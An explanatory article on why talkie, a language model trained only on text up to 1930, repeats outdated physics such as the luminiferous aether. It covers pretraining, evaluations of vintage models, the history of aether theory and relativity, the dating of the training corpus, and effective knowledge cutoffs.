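# Why language models repeat outdated science: the aether, relativity and how learned beliefs go stale

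## A model with a 1930 cutoff that defends the aether

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. Most current models learn largely from the web. In late April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented talkie-1930, a model that had learned only from English text of 1930 or earlier, in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They also put a chat version online for anyone to try. Days later, a user of the social network Bluesky wrote that the model seemed "very stuck in the early 1900s" on some scientific topics, although it had information up to 1931. The user said that it defended the luminiferous aether and distrusted special relativity. Someone replied that this was not very surprising, because some people always refuse to accept a new theory, Einstein never won a Nobel Prize for relativity, and language models reflect "how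 people talked". The blogger Jason Kottke reposted both remarks, without their authors' names, in a thread about talkie.

Nineteenth-century physicists held that a medium called the luminiferous aether filled space and carried light waves, much as air carries sound. Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905, 25 years before talkie's training text ends. The theory holds that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers in steady motion, and it doesn't require an aether. *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026), a physics paper with a short history of the theory, dates its acceptance by most theoretical physicists to about 1911. If the Bluesky user was right, talkie was giving answers that most specialists had abandoned about twenty years before its 1930 cutoff.

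### How a language model learns

A model learns from a body of text called its corpus. Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

Learning begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across the whole corpus. Nobody marks the statements in the corpus as true or false, and a sentence from an 1880 encyclopedia goes through the same procedure as one from a 1928 physics textbook.

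The product is a base model, which only continues text. Given half a sentence about the aether, it will finish the sentence. To turn it into a chat model that answers questions, developers add post-training, a much smaller stage in which the model learns from example conversations and from ratings of its own replies. The Bluesky user's remark was about talkie's behaviour in conversation, so it applies to the base model only indirectly.

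A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest text its developers meant it to learn from. For an ordinary model, that date depends on when the company collected its data. A vintage model is one whose developers chose a historical date and excluded all later text. This use of "vintage" comes from the AI researcher Owain Evans.

### Talkie and its twin

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Its cutoff is 31 December 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. A small amount of later material got past the filter, and Levine and colleagues found traces of the Second World War and the United Nations in the model's answers. Such leakage can only make the model's knowledge too recent, so it can't explain why the model defends the aether.

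Everything in the corpus was originally on paper, and most of it was converted to text by optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads page images and makes many mistakes on old print. The talkie team found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional OCR text reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to 70%. The team adds that conventional OCR struggles with all but the simplest layouts, so it probably handles pages full of equations poorly, though nobody has measured how this affected the physics in the corpus.

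The team released talkie's base and chat versions, along with a "modern twin", a base model with the same architecture that was trained with the same amount of compute on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The twin serves as a control, because any difference between it and the talkie base model most likely comes from their training text. On standard tests, talkie does worse than the twin on knowledge questions, but removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two are close on language understanding and work with numbers. The twin has no chat version, however, so nobody can ask it the Bluesky user's questions in the same conversational form.

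Levine and colleagues also checked whether the cutoff leaves a mark on what the model has learned. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and computed how surprising each one was to the model. Surprisingness here has an exact meaning. If a text is B bytes long and consists of the tokens t₁, t₂, … tₙ, then

surprisingness = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens),

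where p is the probability that the model gave to each token just before seeing it. The unit is bits per byte. A description of 100 bytes to which the model assigns a total probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ scores 1.2, and a less probable one scores higher. For talkie the average rises after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, rose around each vintage model's cutoff. It stayed nearly flat for Llama 3.1, a modern model that was presumably trained on text about all the events. So the model with the 1930 cutoff has very little knowledge of what came after. The test doesn't show which part of the long period before 1931 its answers will draw on.

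### How far to trust the observation

The report about the aether is based on a few chat exchanges with one model. The user posted an image with the remark but didn't say how many times they had asked the question or include another model's answers for comparison.

The missing count matters because a chat model can answer the same question differently each time. The program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If talkie defended the aether in three runs out of ten, someone who asked five times would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of seeing at least one defence, and people post the odd answers. The exchanges show that talkie can defend the aether, but not whether it does so consistently or only occasionally. The wording of the question matters too, since a user who asks about the "luminiferous aether" has already introduced a nineteenth-century term.

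Other people's samples make the observation more plausible, though they are anecdotes of the same kind. Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, asked the chat version for computer code that would draw a pelican on a bicycle. The reply was that such a drawing "was generated in 1860". In a sample in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026), talkie's description of the year 2026 has steamships linking London and New York in ten days, although the liner *Bremen* had already crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929.

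But some of talkie's answers are more dated than others. The same article includes its answer on the chances of a second world war, which refers to "the madness of 1914-1918" and lists China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints, all worries of the 1920s. Its view of talking pictures, the novelty that gave the model its name, falls somewhere in between. Landymore (2026), in *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, quotes an answer that they are overrated and will never replace silent films. The subject belongs to the late 1920s, but Hollywood had almost stopped making silent films by the end of 1930, so the opinion was already out of date. Nothing in the set-up steers these answers towards 1930. Landymore also quotes Duvenaud, who said that talkie has no system prompt (standing instructions given to a chat model before the user's first message) and that, as far as the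 team can tell, it is not capable enough to work out its own cutoff.

Two larger tests of talkie have appeared since, and both help a little. In one, Luo and colleagues asked vintage models to explain historical events and give the year of each. Talkie's chat version was tested on 719 events from before its cutoff, all of which a modern model could identify. It got 34.5% right under strict marking, which required the correct year and some real information beyond the question, and 53.3% when the year did not count. No other vintage model in the comparison scored above 7% on the strict measure. Since talkie still failed on about two thirds of the events under strict marking, it would not be surprising if its knowledge of relativity were also missing or muddled.

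*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the other test, a benchmark of 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Each question comes with a description of the source its answer should resemble, such as an American encyclopedia from 1897. One form of the test compares the probabilities the model assigns to a genuine period answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones, rather than judging text the model writes. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. The table gives the share of correct choices on three kinds of question, and its last column gives the strict event scores from Luo and colleagues.

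| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing to a set subject and source | Knowledge and inference | Explaining dated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% | 2.9% |
| talkie, chat | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% | 34.5% |
| web-trained twin, base | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% | – |

The talkie base model beats its web twin on all three kinds of Chronologic question, so training on old text does help a model learn how people of the period wrote and what they knew. The results for the chat version are mixed. It seems much better informed than the base model when it has to explain an event in its own words, but much worse informed when the researchers score its probabilities on questions of knowledge and inference, where it falls below the web twin. The tasks differ, and a base model with no training in answering questions is bound to explain events badly. Still, the contrast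 is a good reason not to treat a chat answer about the aether as direct evidence of what the model learned in pretraining. Underwood and colleagues also found that vintage models could not compete with commercial models at writing free-form answers.

Neither test settles whether talkie defends the aether by default, which was the Bluesky user's complaint. The first test covers dated events, and the second always names a period and a source. No systematic test of the default behavior seems to have followed. It would not be hard to put a fixed list of questions about light and motion to talkie, the base model and the web twin, many times each. The cutoff could also be varied by using Ranke-4B, a family of equal-sized models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, which is described in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper that introduces vintage models in Polish. If the 1946 model still defended the aether,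 a lack of text from recent years could not be the full explanation.

A larger talkie might also answer differently. In April the team was training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, and hoped to release it in the summer. It does not seem to have come out. In May the talkie page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, still listed only the original three. In September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using such models in psychology, still described the 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest historically bounded models. The models that have come out instead are smaller. The one by Luo and colleagues, for instance, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913.

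### A cutoff is not a point of view

A model with a 1930 cutoff learns from old text differently than a well-read physicist of 1930 did. The physicist had also read a lot of it but had learned to discount most of it. She got her views from her more recent reading and from colleagues, and she could defend the expert consensus, meaning what most active specialists in her field accepted at the time. Talkie's corpus is a large sample of the printed record, meaning everything published in a period, weighted by volume rather than expertise. A newspaper column on the aether counts as much in the corpus as a journal article of the same length.

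The cutoff limits how recent the text in that sample can be, but it does not ensure that the model's answers reflect the newest text. Researchers therefore distinguish the stated cutoff from the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge of a given subject is current. The two dates can be far apart, and the gap can vary by subject, as talkie's answers on European politics and ocean travel suggest. It is puzzling that talkie's knowledge of relativity is out of date, because relativity was among the most famous scientific developments of the three decades before the cutoff, and the corpus includes scientific journals.

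Several causes, alone or together, could explain why talkie defends the aether. Writers may have kept defending it in print long after most theorists had dropped it. The corpus may hold much more text from before 1905 than from after. Next-token training may teach the model to reproduce both sides of a dispute, roughly in proportion to how often each appears, without settling which is right. The wording of a question, or the etiquette manuals and encyclopedias used in talkie's chat training, may also lead it to answer in a more old-fashioned voice than a physicist's.

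## What physicists and print said about the aether up to 1930

Nineteenth-century physicists had good reasons to believe in the aether, and relativity did not remove all of them. By 1930 experiments had ruled out some versions of the aether but not others, so whether talkie is wrong to defend it depends on which version it defends.

### Why light seemed to need a medium

Around 1800 many physicists still followed Newton in thinking that light was a stream of particles. Over the next few decades Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel convinced most of them that it was a wave. Every wave they knew of was a disturbance in some material, such as water, air or a stretched string. Starlight reaches the Earth across space that contains no air, so they reasoned that something else must fill it. Michelson (1881) opened *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* by stating that the wave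 theory "assumes the existence of a medium called the ether".

Experiments with polarised light showed that light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. A fluid can't carry such a wave through its interior, because it doesn't spring back when something pushes one layer sideways over the next, so the aether had to behave like an elastic solid. In a solid, the speed of a sideways wave is the square root of stiffness divided by density, so a speed of 300,000 km per second requires a very light material to be enormously stiff. Yet the planets had to pass through this solid without slowing down. According to *The Optics and Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Janssen and Stachel, 2004), most of the theorists who built mechanical models of the aether apparently didn't worry about this conflict.

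The aether became more useful to physicists as the nineteenth century went on. James Clerk Maxwell's equations treated light as an electromagnetic wave, and in the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves in his laboratory. Physicists could now use one medium to explain several phenomena. The introduction to *The Principle of Relativity* (1920), a Calcutta edition of papers by Einstein and Hermann Minkowski, quotes Lord Kelvin's praise in 1893 for "one ether for light, heat, electricity, magnetism".

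Physicists still did not know how the aether moved. In the 1720s James Bradley had found that astronomers must tilt their telescopes slightly in the direction of the Earth's motion, much as someone walking through vertical rain tilts an umbrella forward. The angle is about 20 seconds of arc, and its tangent is v/c, the Earth's orbital speed (30 km per second) divided by the speed of light. The wave theory explains this easily if the aether stays still while the Earth moves through it. But in that case an aether wind of 30 km per second should blow through every laboratory.

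Experimenters looked for effects of this wind of order v/c, or one part in 10,000, and found none. *From Drag to Invariance* (Weinstein, 2025) begins the series with François Arago, who in 1810 watched starlight pass through a prism at different times of the year. Arago still thought of light as particles and expected the prism to bend it by slightly different amounts as the Earth changed direction, but the amount stayed the same. Fresnel proposed in 1818 that glass and water carry along part of the aether inside them, by just enough to hide the effect. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured this drag in moving water and found the predicted amount. After that, physicists who wanted to detect the wind had to look for effects of order v²/c², or one part in 100 million.

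### The experiment of 1887

Albert Michelson's interferometer could measure effects that small. It splits a beam of light in two, sends the halves along perpendicular paths to mirrors and brings them back together. The recombined light forms a pattern of bright and dark bands called fringes. If one half starts arriving one full wave later, the pattern moves by one fringe.

Suppose each path has length L and the apparatus moves through the aether at speed v. Along the direction of motion, light gains on the far mirror at only c − v on the way out and meets the near one at c + v on the way back. The round trip takes

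t₁ = L/(c − v) + L/(c + v) = (2L/c) × 1/(1 − v²/c²) ≈ (2L/c)(1 + v²/c²).

On the perpendicular path the mirror moves sideways while the light is on its way, so the light has to follow a slanting line, and

t₂ = (2L/c) × 1/√(1 − v²/c²) ≈ (2L/c)(1 + v²/2c²).

The first trip is longer by Lv²/c³ in time, or Lv²/c² in distance. Turning the apparatus through 90° makes the other trip the longer one, which doubles the change. In units of the wavelength λ,

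expected shift = 2Lv²/(λc²).

In his first attempt, in 1881, Michelson overlooked the slanting path and so expected twice the correct shift, which was only 0.04 of a fringe, too small to measure reliably. For the second attempt, he and Edward Morley reflected the light back and forth between several mirrors until L was about 11 metres, or 20 million wavelengths of yellow light. Since v²/c² is 10⁻⁸, the expected shift was 0.4 of a fringe.

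Michelson and Morley mounted the optics on a block of stone 1.5 metres square and floated it on mercury. The stone turned once in six minutes, and one of them read the position of the fringes at sixteen points without stopping it. They took readings around noon and around six in the evening on several days in July 1887. In *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), they reported that the shift in the fringes was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected amount and probably less than a fortieth. Since the shift grows with the square of the speed, any aether wind had to be slower than a quarter of the Earth's orbital speed, or about 7.5 km per second.

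Michelson and Morley concluded that Fresnel's explanation of Bradley's tilt was wrong, because it relied on an aether at rest. They did not conclude that there was no aether. They allowed that the Sun's own motion might have happened to cancel the Earth's that month, and suggested that someone might repeat the experiment on a mountain top in case the Earth was dragging the aether along near its surface. The interferometer result favoured an aether that moves with the Earth, but such an aether made the tilt very hard to explain, so the telescope evidence favoured an aether at rest.

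The idea that this experiment disproved the aether came later. In *Killed by its own obituaries* (2022), a history of the aether's decline, Navarro notes that Einstein first presented the result as the trigger for relativity in a teaching article of 1907, two years after his original paper. *The Rejection of Aether in Physics*, a study of accounts written between 1858 and 2022, finds that the experiment replaced relativity as the usual explanation for the aether's rejection only in the 1990s. So the training data of a model trained on text up to 1930 would include the result many times, but often in books that presented it as a problem to solve within aether theory.

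### Lorentz's aether and Einstein's postulates

Hendrik Lorentz, a Dutch theorist, wanted to keep the idea that the aether was at rest. In *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Aether* (1892) he wrote that after a long search he had found "only one way" to reconcile this idea with the new result, which was to suppose that solid bodies change their dimensions as they move through the aether. George FitzGerald in Dublin had proposed the same thing three years earlier.

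In its final form the hypothesis is that a body moving at speed v shrinks along its direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). Put that into the first of the two travel times and it becomes

(2L/c) × √(1 − v²/c²)/(1 − v²/c²) = (2L/c) × 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

which is exactly the second. The fringes should not move. The change is tiny. As Lorentz worked out in *Michelson's Interference Experiment* (1895), the Earth's diameter would shorten by about 6.5 cm, and no ruler could reveal it because the ruler would shrink as well. The experiment alone fixes only a difference between the two directions, so a moving rod might instead have grown wider. In *The origins of length contraction*, Brown stresses that neither man at first proposed a purely lengthwise contraction.

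It looks like a patch, and at first many physicists thought so. Lorentz had an argument for it, though. If the forces that hold molecules together travel through the aether as electric forces do, then motion through the aether should alter them, and a solid would settle into a new shape. Between 1895 and 1904 he extended the theory to cover other experiments. He had to assume that vibrations slow down in moving bodies and that masses increase, and he introduced a quantity he called local time. Henri Poincaré corrected the remaining equations in 1905. The result was a set of rules for converting the position x and time t of an event, as measured at rest in the aether, into the values x′ and t′ for someone moving at speed v:

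x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − v²/c²), t′ = (t − vx/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²).

That same year, Einstein (1905) derived these rules from two postulates. The laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and light in empty space always travels at c, however its source is moving. The contraction of moving rods and the slowing of moving clocks then follow from how observers measure lengths and times, without a theory of molecular forces. Einstein called the luminiferous aether "superfluous", which is weaker than saying it does not exist.

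| | Lorentz's completed theory | Special relativity |
|---|---|---|
| A state of true rest | Exists (rest in the aether), but nobody can detect it | Does not exist |
| Why a moving rod is shorter | Motion through the aether changes the forces inside it | Observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same time |
| Result of the 1887 experiment | No shift | No shift |
| Mass of a fast electron | Increases with speed | Increases by the same formula |

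An experimenter can't tell Lorentz's theory from Einstein's by measuring which of two rods has really shrunk. If Anna is at rest in the aether and Ben flies past at 0.6c, then on Lorentz's account Ben's metre rod has shrunk to 80 cm, and Anna measures it as 80 cm. When Ben measures Anna's metre rod, his shortened rulers alone would give him 125 cm. But he has to note where both ends are at the same moment, which takes two clocks, and he has set them by light signals, assuming that light travels equally fast in both directions across his ship. On Lorentz's account it doesn't, so his clocks are out of step, and that error brings his answer down to 80 cm. Each finds the other's rod short, as Einstein's theory predicts, and neither can tell who is at rest in the aether.

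Janssen and Stachel call the completed aether theory "empirically fully equivalent to special relativity". But the historian Tetu Hirosige wrote that earlier studies, including Stanley Goldberg's, had conclusively shown that the theory of Lorentz and Poincaré was not equivalent to relativity "as properly understood". The dispute is partly about which version of the theory they mean. Lorentz's 1904 version in practice covered only steady situations, and he didn't yet see that local time is what a moving observer's clocks show. The equivalence holds for the completed version, in which every law of matter obeys the same conversion rules. The dispute is also about what counts as part of a theory. Janssen, in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, treats the two theories as competing interpretations of the same mathematical property.

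Shortly after 1900, Walter Kaufmann and others began measuring the mass of fast electrons. The early results seemed to favour Max Abraham's theory over those of Lorentz and Einstein. In the 1910s physicists came to agree that the best measurements matched the formula that Lorentz and Einstein shared, so the measurements could not decide between their two theories.

If talkie writes that light waves travel in an aether whose motion nobody can detect, that is the position Lorentz held until he died in 1928, and no experiment contradicts it. Writing that experiments have detected an aether wind, or that they refute special relativity, would be a factual mistake by the standards of 1930 as well as today's. The Bluesky user's remark that talkie "distrusted" relativity could refer to either kind of claim.

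### How physicists changed their minds

Most theorists had accepted special relativity by about 1911, but Britain was slower than Germany. *In Defense of Ether* (Goldberg, 1970) attributes this to British attachment to the aether. Andrew Warwick, whose work Navarro summarises, looked instead at how Cambridge taught physicists to solve problems with mathematical methods that assumed the aether. By 1900 the aether no longer led to new results, but it was still part of what counted as an explanation. On Warwick's account, the British gave it up when their idea of a good explanation changed, rather than because of any single finding.

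In November 1919 British astronomers announced that photographs of a solar eclipse showed starlight bending near the Sun by about the amount that general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, predicts. The news made him famous. The result had little direct bearing on the aether, since a believer could say that the aether near the Sun bends light as glass does. Arthur Eddington, who led one of the eclipse expeditions, had written in 1918 that space-time "may be materialised as the aether".

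Einstein then made the matter more confusing with a lecture at Leiden, Lorentz's university, on 27 October 1920, which came out in English two years later as *Ether and the Theory of Relativity*. He said that special relativity "does not compel us to deny ether" and only forbids giving it a state of motion. He objected that Lorentz's version singles out one observer as truly at rest when nothing in experience does, and he called this asymmetry intolerable for a theorist. He added that general relativity gives empty space physical properties that vary from place to place, and that in this sense space without an aether is "unthinkable". He was using the old word for a new thing, with no parts that anyone could follow through time. Navarro records that people who wanted to keep the old aether still quoted the lecture as a retraction.

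The Nobel Prize is weaker evidence of resistance than the reply on Bluesky suggested. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences did avoid relativity when it gave Einstein the 1921 prize, a year late, for his law of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. But he had reached that law by treating light as separate packets of energy, which need no medium to travel through. Navarro argues that by 1909 this work had removed the aether's other main role, as the carrier of light.

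The most serious experimental challenge to relativity came from Dayton Miller, who had worked with Morley in the early 1900s. In 1925 he announced that his interferometer on Mount Wilson in California had detected an aether wind of about nine kilometres per second. A wind that fast would have shifted the fringes in Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment by 0.036 of a fringe, nearly twice the limit they had set, but Miller could reply that their basement had sheltered the apparatus. Relativity predicts no shift at any height. Experimenters rejected Miller's result after several years of dispute, but until then a physicist could reasonably cite a respected colleague's measurements against Einstein.

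By the end of the 1920s, even supporters of the aether knew they had lost the argument. In 1928 Michelson, then 75, called the "beloved old ether" "now abandoned, though I personally still cling a little to it". James Jeans, a physicist who wrote bestselling popular books, said in 1929 that it had "dropped out of science" because physicists could describe everything without it, not because anyone had proved that it didn't exist.

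### What the public read

The printed record was different. In June 1914 the mathematician William Marshall explained relativity to readers of Popular Science Monthly, in an article that Popular Science reprinted in its series *From the archives*. Although he supported Einstein's theory, he set most of the article's physics in the aether. He told readers that light travels in "an imaginary medium, the ether", that this medium is stationary "as many experiments show", and that two observers setting their clocks are both moving through it at an unknown speed.

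Radio brought the aether to a new audience in the 1920s. Listeners wanted to know how a concert in London could reach their living room, and the easy answer was ripples in an unseen medium. Oliver Lodge, a pioneer of wireless, gave that answer on the air to as many as a million people. The Radio Times, which printed his talks, had up to 750,000 readers, and the book based on them, *Ether and Reality*, sold over 25,000 copies in five years. In another book, for amateur radio builders, he warned against thinking that relativity "dispenses with the ether merely because it succeeds in ignoring it". Lodge also had reasons outside physics for believing in the aether, which he came to see as a link between the living and the dead after his son died in the war. But the engineering in his books was sound, and for many readers he was the best-known physicist in Britain.

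Reference books change slowly. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had an article on the aether by Maxwell in 1878 and one by Joseph Larmor, another Cambridge aether theorist, in 1911. The 1922 and 1926 editions reprinted the 1911 volumes and added supplements, so Larmor's article stayed in the current *Britannica* until a new edition replaced it in 1929. The 1926 set contained both Larmor's article and, in its supplement, an article on space-time by Einstein.

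Word counts are a poor guide to scientific opinion, even in scientific journals. Roberto Lalli's survey, which Navarro reports, found that discussion of the aether in American scientific journals peaked in the mid-1920s, long after most theorists had dropped it. Miller's experiments were part of the reason. People write more about a disputed claim than about one that everyone accepts or has abandoned.

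Opponents of the aether also added to the amount written about it. A textbook that introduced relativity through the 1887 experiment first had to explain what the experimenters were looking for. Jeans gave a whole chapter of *The Mysterious Universe* (1930) to the aether, which he thought didn't exist. John Mills warned in 1922 that anyone who explains the new physics through its history can't avoid "the terminology of the older physics of the ether", and he used "ether waves" himself later in the same book.

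People who gave up the aether, on the other hand, often didn't say so in print. John Ambrose Fleming, who invented the first electronic valve, told an audience at the Royal Institution in 1902 that the aether was as real as ordinary matter. He lectured there on wireless again twenty years later, and the book of those lectures doesn't mention the aether. Writers on radio kept quoting his 1902 book throughout the 1920s. Fleming's belief in the aether therefore appears in several editions, while the only printed sign that he may have changed his mind is the word's absence from the later book.

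### Did the old view die with its holders?

Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, wrote in an autobiography published after his death in 1947 that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because it convinces them. The aether seems a good example, since Lodge, Michelson and Lorentz were all born in the early 1850s. But Planck himself was an exception, because he was 47 when Einstein's paper appeared and became one of its first important supporters.

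Researchers who tested Planck's remark with data have found only moderate support for it. In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond found that older British scientists were somewhat slower to accept Darwin's theory of evolution, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened in the life sciences after 452 leading researchers died in mid-career. Papers in their fields by people who had never worked with them rose by about 8%, while former collaborators published less. This supports part of what Planck said, because the death of a leading figure does seem to make room for newcomers. It doesn't show that the researchers who died had been defending false theories, or that their living colleagues never changed their minds.

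Neither study covers physics, and individual cases from the aether's history are mixed. Fleming was 72 when he left the aether out of his lectures. Ralph Hartley, an American engineer who helped to found information theory, was nine years younger than Einstein and finished his education when relativity was already standard. According to an American Institute of Physics exhibit on his papers, he was drafting an aether theory by 1928 and kept sending versions of it to journals until he died in 1970. Age probably had some influence, but training and occupation mattered too, since a medium was more useful to people who built radios than to people who solved field equations.

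The question hardly matters for a model trained on old print, because a physicist's books stay in the library after he dies.

### Two accurate answers for 1930

Any figures here are guesses, because nobody polled physicists in 1930 and nobody seems to have classified the period's texts by the side they took. Perhaps nine in ten theorists would have said that physics did not need a material aether. The majority was probably smaller among experimenters and smaller still among radio engineers. Perhaps half the texts from the 1920s that touched on how light or radio waves travel treated the aether as real or used the word without comment. The proportion must have been well above half across all such texts printed up to 1930, because nearly every book on optics from before 1905 assumed the aether existed.

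An accurate model of a 1930 physicist would therefore give fairly settled answers: light needs no material carrier, special relativity is well established, and Miller's result is almost certainly a mistake. More detailed answers might include that Eddington and sometimes Einstein use "aether" to mean space-time itself, and that Lorentz's aether theory can't be refuted by experiment but has no advantage over Einstein's theory.

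A model that accurately reproduced the print of 1930 would give varying answers if asked many times how light crosses empty space. It would usually describe waves in the aether, sometimes with Victorian confidence and sometimes in Lodge's chatty radio style. In a good number of answers it would report that Einstein had abolished the aether, and in a few it would call him a fraud. A chat model that defended the aether now and then would fit this pattern well, but the balance of opinion in old books would not explain one that defended it every time.

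## How much of the training text comes from before relativity

Nearly every book on optics from before 1905 assumed that the aether existed, so the age of a model's training text matters. A page picked at random from talkie's corpus could come from 1925 or from 1875.

### When the books came out

Luo and colleagues have published more about their corpus than the talkie team has about its own. They trained TypewriterLM, their model with a 1913 cutoff, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, most of it from the nineteenth century. Scanned books from Harvard Library make up 97.7% of the total, and books from the British Library another 1.7%. Scientific papers from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, make up 0.13%, or about 70 million tokens, roughly a third of the amount from parliamentary debates. Pretraining repeated the whole corpus about 2.6 times, which didn't change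 these proportions.

Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, counted the Harvard volumes by decade. The count covers all languages but leaves out periodicals and undated volumes, which make up nearly a third of the collection. Of the rest, 691,144 volumes date from 1800 to 1929. The number per decade grew by about 2% a year between the 1820s and the 1900s, then halved in the 1910s and fell by two thirds in the 1920s. Copyright probably explains much of the second drop, because Google began scanning at Harvard in 2006, when American law still protected many books from 1923 onwards. Only 12.9% of the 1800–1929 volumes come from 1910 or later, and 3.3% from the 1920s. The middle volume dates from about 1888, the year after Michelson and Morley's experiment.

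An idealised corpus shows how much the growth of printing matters. Suppose it covers the 130 years from 1801 to 1930 and output grows at a constant rate g. The share that comes from the last n of its N years is

share = (1 − (1 + g)⁻ⁿ) / (1 − (1 + g)⁻ᴺ),

or just n/N if output never grows. Setting n to 25 gives the share printed after 1905, and setting it to 11 gives the share printed after 1919, the year of the eclipse announcement.

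| Corpus | Middle year | Printed after 1905 | Printed after 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1865 | 19% | 8.5% |
| Growth of 2% a year | 1899 | 42% | 21% |
| Growth of 4% a year | 1913 | 63% | 35% |
| Harvard books, 1800–1929 | 1888 | about 21% | 3% |

The 21% in the last row is based on the assumption that the volumes of the 1900s are spread evenly over the decade. If the collection had kept growing by 2% a year until 1930, about two fifths of it would date from after special relativity. The real share is half that, close to what it would be if output had stayed flat for a century. With a 1913 cutoff, like TypewriterLM's, the share falls to about an eighth.

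Nobody outside the talkie team can do the same calculation for talkie, because the team has listed the kinds of text it used but hasn't broken them down by date. Willison quotes Levine's promise to "publish more on the corpus in the future", but no breakdown seems to have appeared since. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) confirms that talkie's corpus includes the Harvard books. But that collection holds only about 106 billion tokens of English, against talkie's 260 billion, so more than half of talkie's text must come from elsewhere. This other text may be more recent on average, because newspapers and patents multiplied in the early twentieth century. A reasonable guess is that a third of talkie's corpus was written after 1905, though a fifth or a half would not be surprising.

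### How little of it is physics

Most of the later text has nothing to do with light. Cargnelutti and colleagues used a small model to sort the Harvard volumes by subject. It classified 24% as language and literature, 13% as law and 11% as science, a category that ranges from mathematics to botany. Library cataloguers had given subject headings to fewer than half of the volumes. Their twenty most common headings include botany, plants and geology, but not physics.

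If a tenth of the science books are about physics, and their dates follow the pattern of the whole collection, Harvard would have about 12,000 physics volumes. About 2,500 would have come out after 1905, and about half of those would be in English. At the collection's average length, those English books would contain around 270 million tokens, or 0.1% of a corpus the size of talkie's. Many would be about heat or electrical machinery and never mention relativity.

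Even so, a thousand physics books is more than any student reads, and a model can learn a good deal from them. Their small share of the corpus matters less than the balance between older and newer physics books. If the physics books in the Harvard collection follow the same pattern of dates as the rest, about four were published before relativity for every one published after it, and the later one might well defend the aether too.

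Cleaning may further reduce the share of training text that covers relativity. Luo and colleagues discarded fragments with a high proportion of capital letters or symbols, and Harvard paragraphs shorter than 100 characters. An equation printed on its own line would often fail one of these tests. A similar filter on the Polish corpus in *Wieszcz-XIX* removed a tenth of the lines but 52% of the digits. Such filters could remove whole steps of the argument from a 1908 paper on relativity, but would remove very little from an 1880s essay on the aether, which consists mostly of words. Nobody seems to have measured how much physics these filters remove.

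### Old claims under new dates

The date on a title page also does not always show how old a book's content is. *back to basics*, a blog post about counting words in some 33,000 scanned books, warns that the date of publication is not the date of writing. The GDELT Project, which processed 3.5 million scanned volumes, found that libraries also differ in how they date reprints and periodicals. A count by decade would place the 1926 set of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in the 1920s, for example, although its aether article dates from 1911.

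Developers can remove only those reprints that closely match an earlier copy. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that 3.8% of the Harvard volumes were near-duplicates of others, but their method did not count two volumes as duplicates if their lengths differed by 15% or more. So a physics textbook of 1880 reissued in 1910 with several new chapters on radioactivity would count as a new book, even if its chapters on light had not changed. Lowry-Duda and colleagues have since marked duplicate paragraphs across the whole collection. With their data, someone could measure how much text dated after 1905 repeats older text word for word. Someone could also count mentions of the aether by year, excluding the anaesthetic of the same name.

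Library dates can also make a text look older than it is. Catalogues often date a journal's volumes by the year the series began, so a volume from 1920 can appear under 1882.

### The effective cutoff and how to measure it

A model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one because text about recent years is scarce. In *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues introduced a way to measure the effective cutoff. They tested models on monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles to see which versions each model predicted best. The effective cutoff was often earlier than the date the developer stated, partly because new collections of web pages include many old ones.

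Later work has also used questions about events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares companies' stated cutoffs with the boundaries it measures in their models' knowledge. Google gave a cutoff of August 2024 for its 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, but the benchmark found one boundary in February 2023 and another in May 2024. Two boundaries suggest that a model's knowledge thins out before it ends. The measured cutoff can also be later than the stated one. According to *Re-Search* (2026), the developer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent Chinese model, gave about May 2025 as the latest date for some of its data, while an outside audit put the effective cutoff at July.

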